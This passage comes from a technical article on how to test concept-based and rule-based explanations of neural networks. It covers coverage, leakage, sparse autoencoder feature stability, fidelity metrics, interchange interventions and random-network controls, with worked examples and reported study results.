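To build p, CME trains classifiers to predict each concept from the activations of each layer, using a small set of images with concept labels and a larger set without them. For each concept, it then keeps the layer that predicts it best. To build q, it fits a decision tree or a logistic regression (a classifier based on a weighted sum) to the network's own outputs, with only the predicted concepts as inputs.

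#### Simple shapes and birds

Kazhdan and colleagues first used dSprites, a set of computer-generated images of simple shapes that contains every combination of six properties, including shape, size and position. One network classified the shape and another the combination of shape and size, both with 100 per cent accuracy. With only 100 labelled images, CME found the concepts each task needed and, as it should, had little success with the others.

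The second test used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. After cleaning, each photograph had labels for 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The network being explained had an accuracy of 82.7 per cent. It was compared with Net2Vec, which reads concepts from one layer, and a concept bottleneck model trained on the same dataset.

| Measure | Shape | Shape and size | Birds |
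|---|---|---|---|
| CME fidelity (%) | 100.0 | 99.3 | 74.4 |
| Net2Vec fidelity (%) | 24.5 | 38.3 | 73.8 |
| Bottleneck model's agreement with the network (%) | – | – | 77.5 |
| CME accuracy (%) | 100.0 | 99.3 | 70.8 |

The dSprites results are close to a best case because the concepts define the classes and the network makes no mistakes, so any perfect classifier of shapes would also have perfect fidelity. Conditions on the bird dataset are closer to typical, and there CME disagrees with the network on about a quarter of the images.

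Kazhdan and colleagues attribute the gap to information outside the 112 concepts. They infer that the network must use such information because the bottleneck model, which can use only concepts it has learned from the photographs, was 75.7 per cent accurate, seven percentage points below the network.

Another CME result makes this conclusion less certain. A classifier given the true concept labels identified 96.4 per cent of the birds correctly, and 32 of the concepts were enough for more than 96 per cent. The concepts are therefore ample for identifying the species, but CME's detectors often predict them wrongly, with at least four errors in a quarter of the test images. The low fidelity could come from these errors, from the network's use of other information, or from both. CME also uses only yes-or-no concept predictions, so it would lose any graded information about wing colour that the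 network used.

Kazhdan and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they replaced predicted concepts with true ones, but accuracy does not measure fidelity. It would be more informative to fit q to the network's outputs using the true concepts and measure its fidelity. If fidelity stayed low, missing concepts would be a more likely cause than poor detectors.

#### Completeness and leakage

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) measures coverage as completeness, which is how sufficient a set of concepts is to explain a network's predictions. If the set is complete, the concept scores contain everything needed to predict the output. The paper's ConceptSHAP method then uses ideas from game theory to give each concept an importance score.

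In the invented network, crowd and tree tops are not a complete set of concepts. Image D has a crowd activation of 0.0, a tree tops activation of 0.2 and enough grass to make it a forest. A photograph with the same crowd and tree tops activations but no grass would be a street, so no function of those two activations alone could give both answers.

Completeness is a necessary check, but meaningless concepts can satisfy it. Any three independent directions in the invented network's last hidden layer preserve all its activations, so they form a complete set whatever they represent. Yeh and colleagues therefore also favour interpretability when discovering concepts. A set can also be sufficient because its concepts correlate with what the network really uses.

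Concept bottleneck models do not guarantee coverage, even though their final classifier receives only concept values, because those values can carry additional information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the training labels record only whether a crowd is present, and the crowd unit gives 0.9 for crowds in streets and 0.7 for crowds in forests. Both values correctly indicate a crowd, but the final classifier can use the difference to identify the class. If it does, the coefficient on "crowd" includes the effect of whatever caused the difference.

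Training the concept part before the final classifier removes the incentive to encode extra class information in the concept values, though these values may still vary with the background. Rounding them to 0 or 1 prevents leakage through small differences but discards graded information. The pattern of errors across many rounded concepts could still reveal something about the class.

Sparse autoencoders can have many more features than a person could label, but they may still miss some of what the network represents. Peng and colleagues note that the activations an autoencoder rebuilds contain less information than the originals. They describe a study of 113 text classification tasks in which classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features did not outperform those trained on the model's activations. They still consider autoencoders useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to test.

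### A feature means the same thing across inputs and runs

A feature's name must be correct on all the inputs an explanation covers, not just on the examples used to choose the name. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that is active on the word "wait" both when a model reconsiders its reasoning and when the text asks someone to wait by an entrance. If the feature were named "reconsidering", a rule that used it would wrongly apply to the second case, and could miss text that describes a change of plan without the word "wait".

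Such features are common in autoencoders trained on single tokens. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 features at random from one of these autoencoders and found that only 17.2 per cent responded to a stable idea rather than to surface details such as a fixed phrase or punctuation. Training an autoencoder on the average activations of longer passages raised the share to 34.8 per cent.

#### Splitting and absorption

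Autoencoders can also divide a concept in ways that readers can't tell from its name. In feature splitting, an autoencoder learns several narrow features instead of one broad one, such as "bare branches", "palms" and "distant forest" instead of "tree tops". The coefficient on any one of them understates the effect of trees.

Feature absorption leaves a broad feature in place but stops it from activating on some of the examples it should cover. An autoencoder could represent a palm with two active features, "tree tops" and "palm fronds", or with a single "palm" feature whose direction includes tree tops. Training favours the second option because it needs fewer active features, so the "tree tops" feature stays off for palms. The condition "not tree tops" in a rule would then be true of a photograph full of palm trees.

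Bhalla and colleagues connect splitting with curved concepts such as the weekday circle. An autoencoder can represent a curve with a small group of features that are active together, or with many features that each respond to a short stretch of it. They found that autoencoders tend to mix the two, which makes the overall shape hard to see from any single feature. They recommend looking for groups of features that work together.

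#### Differences between training runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same features if those features are natural parts of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activations, not a definitive list of what the model uses.

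Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5 per cent. The shares depended on how the autoencoder limits the number of active features:

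| Type of autoencoder | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK, which keeps the 64 largest activations | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

The 75 per cent and the earlier 30 per cent are not directly comparable, because the models, the numbers of features and the ways of counting differ. Gerasimov and colleagues counted two features as matching if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. This allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, so even a stable feature may have a somewhat different meaning in another run. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which builds on Paulo and Belrose's approach, counts a feature as shared only if the encoders match as well.

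The unstable features matter less than one would expect from their number. Removing them affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they were active. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned fragments of words far more often than descriptions of stable ones (38.9 against 11.3 per cent). Longer training did not eliminate the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

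Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, the region of activation space that they covered together was similar from run to run. The invented network shows how this can happen. One method might divide the vegetation part of its activations into tree tops and grass, and another might choose two different directions in the same plane:

| Directions | Coefficients | Contributions in image B | Total |
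|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | −1.5 and −1.0 | −1.2 and −0.2 | −1.4 |
| (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −1.8 and 0.1 | −1.368 and −0.032 | −1.4 |

The first explanation has two important features and the second has one important feature and one that seems irrelevant, yet both give every photograph the same score. A coefficient for the whole group of features, or the group's total contribution, would be more reproducible than separate coefficients for each feature.

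Stability is also a useful check on feature descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score well, but very few features were stable. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

### What rules need, what coefficients need and what can be tested

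Rules and coefficients need most of the same premises, but coefficients need a stronger version of the first premise because they depend on how much of a concept is present as well as whether it is present.

| Premise | Rules | Coefficients | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units or directions | Thresholds must separate inputs with the concept from those without it | The amount along a direction must also track the size of the effect | Predict the concept from the activations, then intervene |
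| One concept each | Needed for each condition, though a condition can combine several units | Needed for each direction, though a direction can combine several units | Check weak as well as strong activations on new inputs |
| Concepts can be told apart | Needed | Needed | Only with inputs or interventions that separate the concepts |
| Full coverage | Needed to explain all outputs | Needed, unless the explanation reports a residual | Measure fidelity or completeness |
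| Same meaning | Needed across all inputs covered | Needed across all inputs covered | Try new inputs and repeat the training |

Agreement between training runs matters mainly for features that a second network has learned. ERIC uses filters from the network it explains, so there is no separate dictionary to compare between runs, although retraining the network could still change the filters. A local explanation also requires less than a global one, because its concepts only have to be correct for one input.

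These tests can refute a premise more easily than they can confirm it. If an intervention on a concept does not have the expected effect, that is evidence against the claim that the network uses the concept, unless another part of the network compensates. High fidelity or completeness does not establish coverage, because leakage and correlated concepts can produce the same result. The premise that two concepts can be told apart is the hardest to check, because the problem cannot be detected from inputs in which they always occur together.

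## Measuring fidelity to the underlying model

Two explanations can have the same fidelity but differ on what the network uses. The usefulness of a fidelity figure depends on which inputs it covers, how well guessing would score on them, and whether the explanation still matches the network when the network's activations are changed.

### Agreement with the network

For a network f, an explanation g and a set of inputs x:

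fidelity = inputs for which g(x) = f(x) ÷ all inputs

Accuracy uses the same formula with the correct labels in place of f(x). Wang, Wang and Tang (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method*, calculate both measures for their rules and call agreement with the correct labels "predictivity". Two models with almost equal accuracy can still disagree on individual cases. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, trained a network on survey data about contraception and used a version of TREPAN to fit a decision tree to its outputs. The tree was right in 65.1 per cent of the test cases and the network in 64.7 per cent, but they gave different answers in 6.4 per cent.

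A high percentage can also come from guessing. If a network labels 95 of 100 photographs as forests, the explanation "always forest" has a fidelity of 95 per cent without using the photographs at all. One correction is to measure how much of the remaining gap an explanation closes:

corrected fidelity = (fidelity − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

A rule with 96 per cent fidelity then scores only 0.2. In the invented network, always guessing "street" matches three of the six photographs, so a fidelity of five out of six becomes 0.67.

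Fidelity must be measured on inputs that were not used to build the explanation, because a list with a separate rule for every training photograph would match the network on all of them and could still fail to match it on a new one.

Results by class can reveal differences that the total hides. With thresholds of 0.5, these two rule sets for the invented network have the same fidelity:

| Name | Street if | Streets matched | Forests matched | Fidelity |
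|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-crowd rules | neither tree tops nor grass | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| Crowd rules | crowd, or neither tree tops nor grass | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 6 |

The no-crowd rules are wrong about image B, and the crowd rules are wrong about image E. Wang, Wang and Tang also report the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's inputs that the rules detect with the share of the rules' detections that are right. For streets, the F1 score is 0.80 for the no-crowd rules and 0.86 for the crowd rules.

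Coefficients produce a score as well as a class, so the explanation's scores can be compared with the network's. The approximation from two concepts, 0.5 + 2.0 × people − 1.8 × vegetation, differs from the invented network's score by an average of 0.04 over the six photographs and accounts for 99.9 per cent of its variance. Correlation is a less demanding measure because it ignores scale. An explanation that doubled each of the network's scores would have a correlation of 1 and a fidelity of 100 per cent, but its scores would be wrong by an average of 1.2. It would put the probability that image B is a street at 86 per cent instead of 71. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The 50 per cent that Ameisen and colleagues reported is agreement on the most likely token, which also ignores how confident the model is.

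### Complete rule lists

A rule list can match a network on every possible input if it is long enough. NN2Rules builds such lists for small ReLU networks whose inputs are categories, such as a colour or an income range. For each unit in the first layer, it finds the combinations of inputs that make the unit active and records the weighted sum that the unit then passes on. For each unit in the next layer, it combines these conditions, adds up the sums and finds when the result is positive, and it continues this way to the output. Because it keeps the sums instead of reducing each unit to on or off, it avoids the loss of information that limits ERIC.

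Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. The tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. Each property is 1 if present and 0 if not, and the network simplifies to:

n₁ = ReLU(3 × red + medium + big − 3)

n₂ = ReLU(red + medium + big − 1)

score = n₁ + n₂ − 1

A big red tomato gives n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 1, so the score is 1 and the tomato is ripe. Both units are zero for a small red tomato and for every yellow one, so the score is −1. The complete list has two rules for ripe tomatoes, "red and big" and "red and medium".

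They also extracted complete lists from four networks, each with only nine hidden units, and then made shorter lists by keeping the rules that applied to at least one training example:

| Data | Possible inputs | Rules, complete list | Rules, shorter list | Fidelity, shorter list (%) | Fidelity on network's errors, shorter list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
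| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9 | 93.3 |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5 | 53.1 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5 | 53.8 |

All four complete lists have a fidelity of 100 per cent by construction. The rule counts cover only one of the two classes. On the income data, dropping 96 per cent of the rules lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point, so most of the rules covered combinations that rarely occurred. The lists are also long partly because NN2Rules always adds conditions in the same order, which Lal and Mithal acknowledge can split one broad rule into several narrow ones.

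The last column matters to anyone investigating why a network makes mistakes, because an explanation of a mistake has to reproduce it. On the car data, the shorter list matched 53.8 per cent of the network's errors, and the TREPAN tree, which had slightly higher overall fidelity, matched 38.5 per cent. These percentages are consistent with seven and five matches out of 13 errors, so the difference is probably two cars. On the nursery data, the tree matched 87.5 per cent of the errors and the shorter list matched 53.1 per cent.

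Complete lists are possible here because the inputs are a few named categories. There are far too many possible photographs to list, and individual pixels have no useful names. Rules over units are shorter because they start late in the network, but they depend on thresholds and the units' names.

### Length and human understanding

Whether a shorter explanation is worth a loss of fidelity depends partly on how well people can use longer ones. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using rule sets they had written themselves. They analysed answers from 367 people, who used the rules to choose food or medicine for aliens, a subject nobody knew anything about beforehand. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one observation would change the answer.

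Each additional line added about one second to the response time, and each newly defined concept added about six. Over the ranges tested, longer rule sets slowed people by roughly 10 seconds and new concepts by roughly 20. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both settings, but the effect of length was significant in only one. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a repeated condition was written out inside the rules than when it was given its own name, contrary to what Lage and colleagues had expected.

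None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so participants probably compensated for harder rules by taking longer. Participants were less accurate on questions about a changed observation than on direct predictions, which is a concern for explanations meant to show what would happen if something were different.

For rules over units, the study suggests reducing the number of different filters before reducing the number of lines. The evidence is indirect because "crowd" is a familiar word, while the study's concepts were new to the participants. The longest rule set also had only ten lines, plus any definitions, so the results do not show how people would manage with 163 or 12,802 rules.

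### Equal fidelity and different causes

The no-crowd rules and the crowd rules both match five of the six photographs, but changing the activations can show which set is right. In images C, D and F, the crowd unit is below its threshold. Setting its activation to 1.2 raises the network's scores to 0.5, 1.7 and 2.65, so the output is street each time. The crowd rules also give street for all three, but the no-crowd rules still give forest for C and D because they do not depend on crowds.

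| Change | Images | Network's outputs | No-crowd rules agree | Crowd rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A to F | 3 streets, 3 forests | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Crowd set to 1.2 | C, D, F | street, street, street | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Crowd set to 0 | A, B, E | street, forest, forest | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tree tops set to 1.5 | A, B, F | street, forest, forest | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Inserting a concept and removing it can therefore give different results. If the only test had been to remove crowds, the two rule sets would have remained tied. The no-crowd rules even gain a match on image B, because removing the crowd changes the network's output to forest, which these rules already predicted.

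Inserting tree tops into image B changes the network's output to forest, but the crowd rules still give street. Crowds do affect the network's output, but the rules give them too much weight, since any crowd above the threshold outweighs any amount of trees.

The same tests work on images. Ghorbani and colleagues removed whole concepts from photographs, and VisionLogic blurs regions until a predicate becomes false. Editing the image also tests the earlier layers, but it may change more than the intended concept.

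### Copying activations between inputs

The value of 1.2 is image A's crowd activation. Researchers call it an interchange intervention when they copy an activation from one input into the network's calculation for another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use such copies to test whether a simple causal model describes how a network works:

1. They write down a simple model with intermediate variables.
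2. For each variable, they choose a place in the network that might represent it.
3. They run the network on a base input and a source input, and copy the activations at that place from the source run into the base run.
4. They make the same replacement in the simple model and compare the two outputs.

One example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesised simple model first adds x and y, then adds z. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), copying the partial sum from the source run into the base run should change the answer from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If every such copy has the predicted effect, for every variable in the simple model, that model is a causal abstraction of the network. When agreement is imperfect, the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of copies that give the predicted output.

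For the invented network, the six photographs form 36 pairs of base and source, including each image paired with itself. When the crowd activation is copied from source to base in each pair, the crowd rules match the network's answer in 32 cases (89 per cent) and the no-crowd rules match it in 28 (78 per cent). Always answering "street" would match it in 20 (56 per cent).

The 78 per cent overstates how well the no-crowd rules match the network, because they predict that copying a crowd activation never changes the output. Geiger and colleagues therefore concentrate on pairs for which the simple model predicts a different output after the copy. The crowd rules predict such a change for 12 pairs, and the network gives the predicted output in 10 of them. The no-crowd rules never predict a change, so they earn no credit on this measure.

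Copying activations is also a stricter test than training a detector. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for the logical relation between the grammatical objects of the two sentences, such as "odd idea" and "idea". A detector could identify this relation from the activations at nearly all the places they examined, but copying the activations had the expected effect at only a few. The information was present in many places where the network did not appear to use it.

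#### A price check in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied this test to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They asked it to answer "yes" only if an amount lay between two prices, and it was right 85 per cent of the time. They then compared four causal models:

| Causal model | Variable copied | Best interchange accuracy | Random baseline |
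|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both limits | Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point | The mid-point of the price range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Price range | The two prices as a single item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

All four solve the task perfectly, so they give the same answers and have the same ordinary fidelity. Their predictions differ only when a variable is copied from a source input into a base input. Suppose the base asks whether $7 is between $3 and $8, and the source asks whether $1 is between $0 and $5. In both, the amount is above the lower price, so copying that fact should leave the answer at "yes". Copying the source's midpoint of $2.50 should change the answer to "no", because $7 is $4.50 from that midpoint and half the width of the base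 range is $2.50.

Alpaca may spread each of these variables across many neurons, so Wu and colleagues trained a rotation of its 4,096 activations at each place they tested to find the directions along which copying best matched the causal model. In successful runs, each variable needed 5 to 10 per cent of the available dimensions.

A search this flexible could fit chance patterns in the training examples. Wu and colleagues therefore found directions using one price range and tested them on another, where the interchange accuracy was 0.95, the same as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. It was 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text to the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". This is good evidence that Alpaca represents comparisons with the price limits. But the test can only compare models that somebody has proposed, and Wu and colleagues note that even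 a perfect score would not rule out another correct description.

### Activations outside the normal range

Setting the crowd activation to 1.2 in image C gives it strong activations for both crowd and tree tops, a combination that none of the six photographs has. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce activations the network would never produce on its own. The network's response may then reveal little about its normal behaviour.

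Copying a unit's value from one input to another can produce activations outside the normal distribution. Suppose the normal activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1, centred on zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value into the second input gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough copies, this happens for almost every shape except a box whose sides line up with the units. They also found shifts away from the normal distribution with three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and the search that Wu and colleagues used.

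Such a shift has no effect on the next layer's output if that output does not depend on the changed direction. The invented network's last layer always calculates the same weighted sum, so an unusual combination there cannot trigger a hidden calculation. The result for image C is therefore correct for that layer, though it does not show how the earlier layers would process a photograph of a crowd among trees.

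Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which the shift does matter. It adds up the outputs of three ReLU units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. They took the average difference between inputs of class A and class B and added it to an input of class B. The score rose from 0 to 0.5, but the whole increase came from a unit that is inactive on every natural input in the example. Someone who looked only at the output would have counted the test as a success and concluded that the added difference is what makes an input belong to class A.

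Several methods can reduce the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) mentions causal scrubbing, which takes replacement activations from other inputs, and optimal ablation, which chooses replacement values that cause as little distortion as possible. Real activations are usually better replacements than arbitrary ones, but as the disc example shows, they can still form abnormal combinations.

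Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the search for directions that pulls each altered set of activations towards the average of natural ones with the same values for the variables. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task, the distance between altered and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent, and the directions worked better on classes left out of the search. They warn that a smaller shift reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

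A third response is to flag suspicious results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score a language model's answers, measures how far each altered activation is from its usual distribution. It flags an activation as a possible false result if it is more than two units away and its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the outputs. The library warns the user if more than 30 per cent of the tested components are flagged. This warning is useful, but an unusual activation with a large effect may still work through the network's normal pathways, so these cut-offs cannot separate true results from false ones.

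The search can also be too flexible. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently expressive mapping can align any network with any algorithm. Wu and colleagues restricted their mapping to a rotation, which is much less flexible, and tested it on new inputs. High interchange accuracy would be weak evidence without either safeguard.

### From the rule to the network and from the name to the unit

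The explanation "crowds count for street" combines the claims that a certain unit affects the output as the rule describes and that this unit responds to crowds. Ordinary fidelity tests only the first claim. If somebody renamed the crowd unit "grass", the tree tops unit "crowd" and the grass unit "tree tops", the no-crowd rules would become "street if neither crowd nor tree tops". They would still match five of six photographs, because the calculation would use the same units.

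Copying activations does not test the names either, because setting the crowd unit to 1.2 changes that unit whether or not it responds to crowds. Testing the name requires evidence from the inputs, such as the new images Dalal and colleagues used to check their labels, or a photograph before and after someone edits a crowd into it.

We can also test the whole explanation as a reader would use it. People mark which concepts they see in each photograph, and the rules use these marks instead of the units' activations. Suppose the people agree with the units everywhere except in image D, where they notice a small crowd that the unit missed. The crowd rules now give "street" for D, but the network's output is "forest", so their fidelity falls from five out of six to four. A reader who knows only the names could expect this lower fidelity.

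The combined test can hide errors, though. If people agreed with the units everywhere except in image E, where they saw no crowd, the crowd rules would give forest and match the network on all six photographs. The unit's error in detecting a crowd would cancel the rule's error about the crowd's effect. Reporting the two separate tests alongside the combined one would reveal this and help explain results such as CME's low fidelity on birds.

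### Random networks and reference models

A control with random weights can show whether an explanation reflects anything the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues popularised this kind of test in 2018, when they randomised the weights of image networks and found that some heatmap methods produced much the same pictures as before.

Wu and colleagues repeated their search on the first layer of a language model with Alpaca's architecture but random weights. The model could not do the price task, yet the search found directions with an interchange accuracy of up to 69 per cent. Always predicting the most common answer would have scored 66 per cent. The accuracy fell to zero on every test with changed prompts and when they tried the directions on another random network. The 69 per cent is also close to the scores of the two weaker causal models on the trained Alpaca (70 and 72 per cent),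 which supports treating those scores as failures.

Sparse autoencoders need the same control, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that descriptions of their features can score well even on a random network.

A method can have high fidelity on a random network without being faulty, because such a network still computes a function. NN2Rules would reproduce that function with 100 per cent fidelity. The random-network control tests the stronger claim that the rules or features describe something the network learned in training.

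An explanation can also contain errors from the tool that produced it. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, trained a decoder that turns a classifier's activations back into images, so that people can see what a layer retains. They compared the decoded images with those of a reference model with the same architecture that learned only to reproduce its inputs. Both models lost the detailed texture of handbags, so that loss could not be attributed to the classifier. Only the reference model preserved the exact shades of grey, which suggests that the classifier had discarded them.

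### What to report

A report of fidelity should state:

- which network the explanation describes, and whether anyone retrained that network to make it easier to explain;
- how many inputs the test used, and whether they were separate from those used to build the explanation;
- agreement with the network, accuracy on the correct labels and the score of a simple baseline;
- results for each class and for the network's errors, with the number of cases;
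- the size of the errors, if the explanation predicts scores or probabilities;
- the number of rules and of different concepts;
- which concepts or activations the researchers changed, what happened, and how far the changes went outside the normal range;
- separate evidence for the names, and the results of the same method on a network with random weights.
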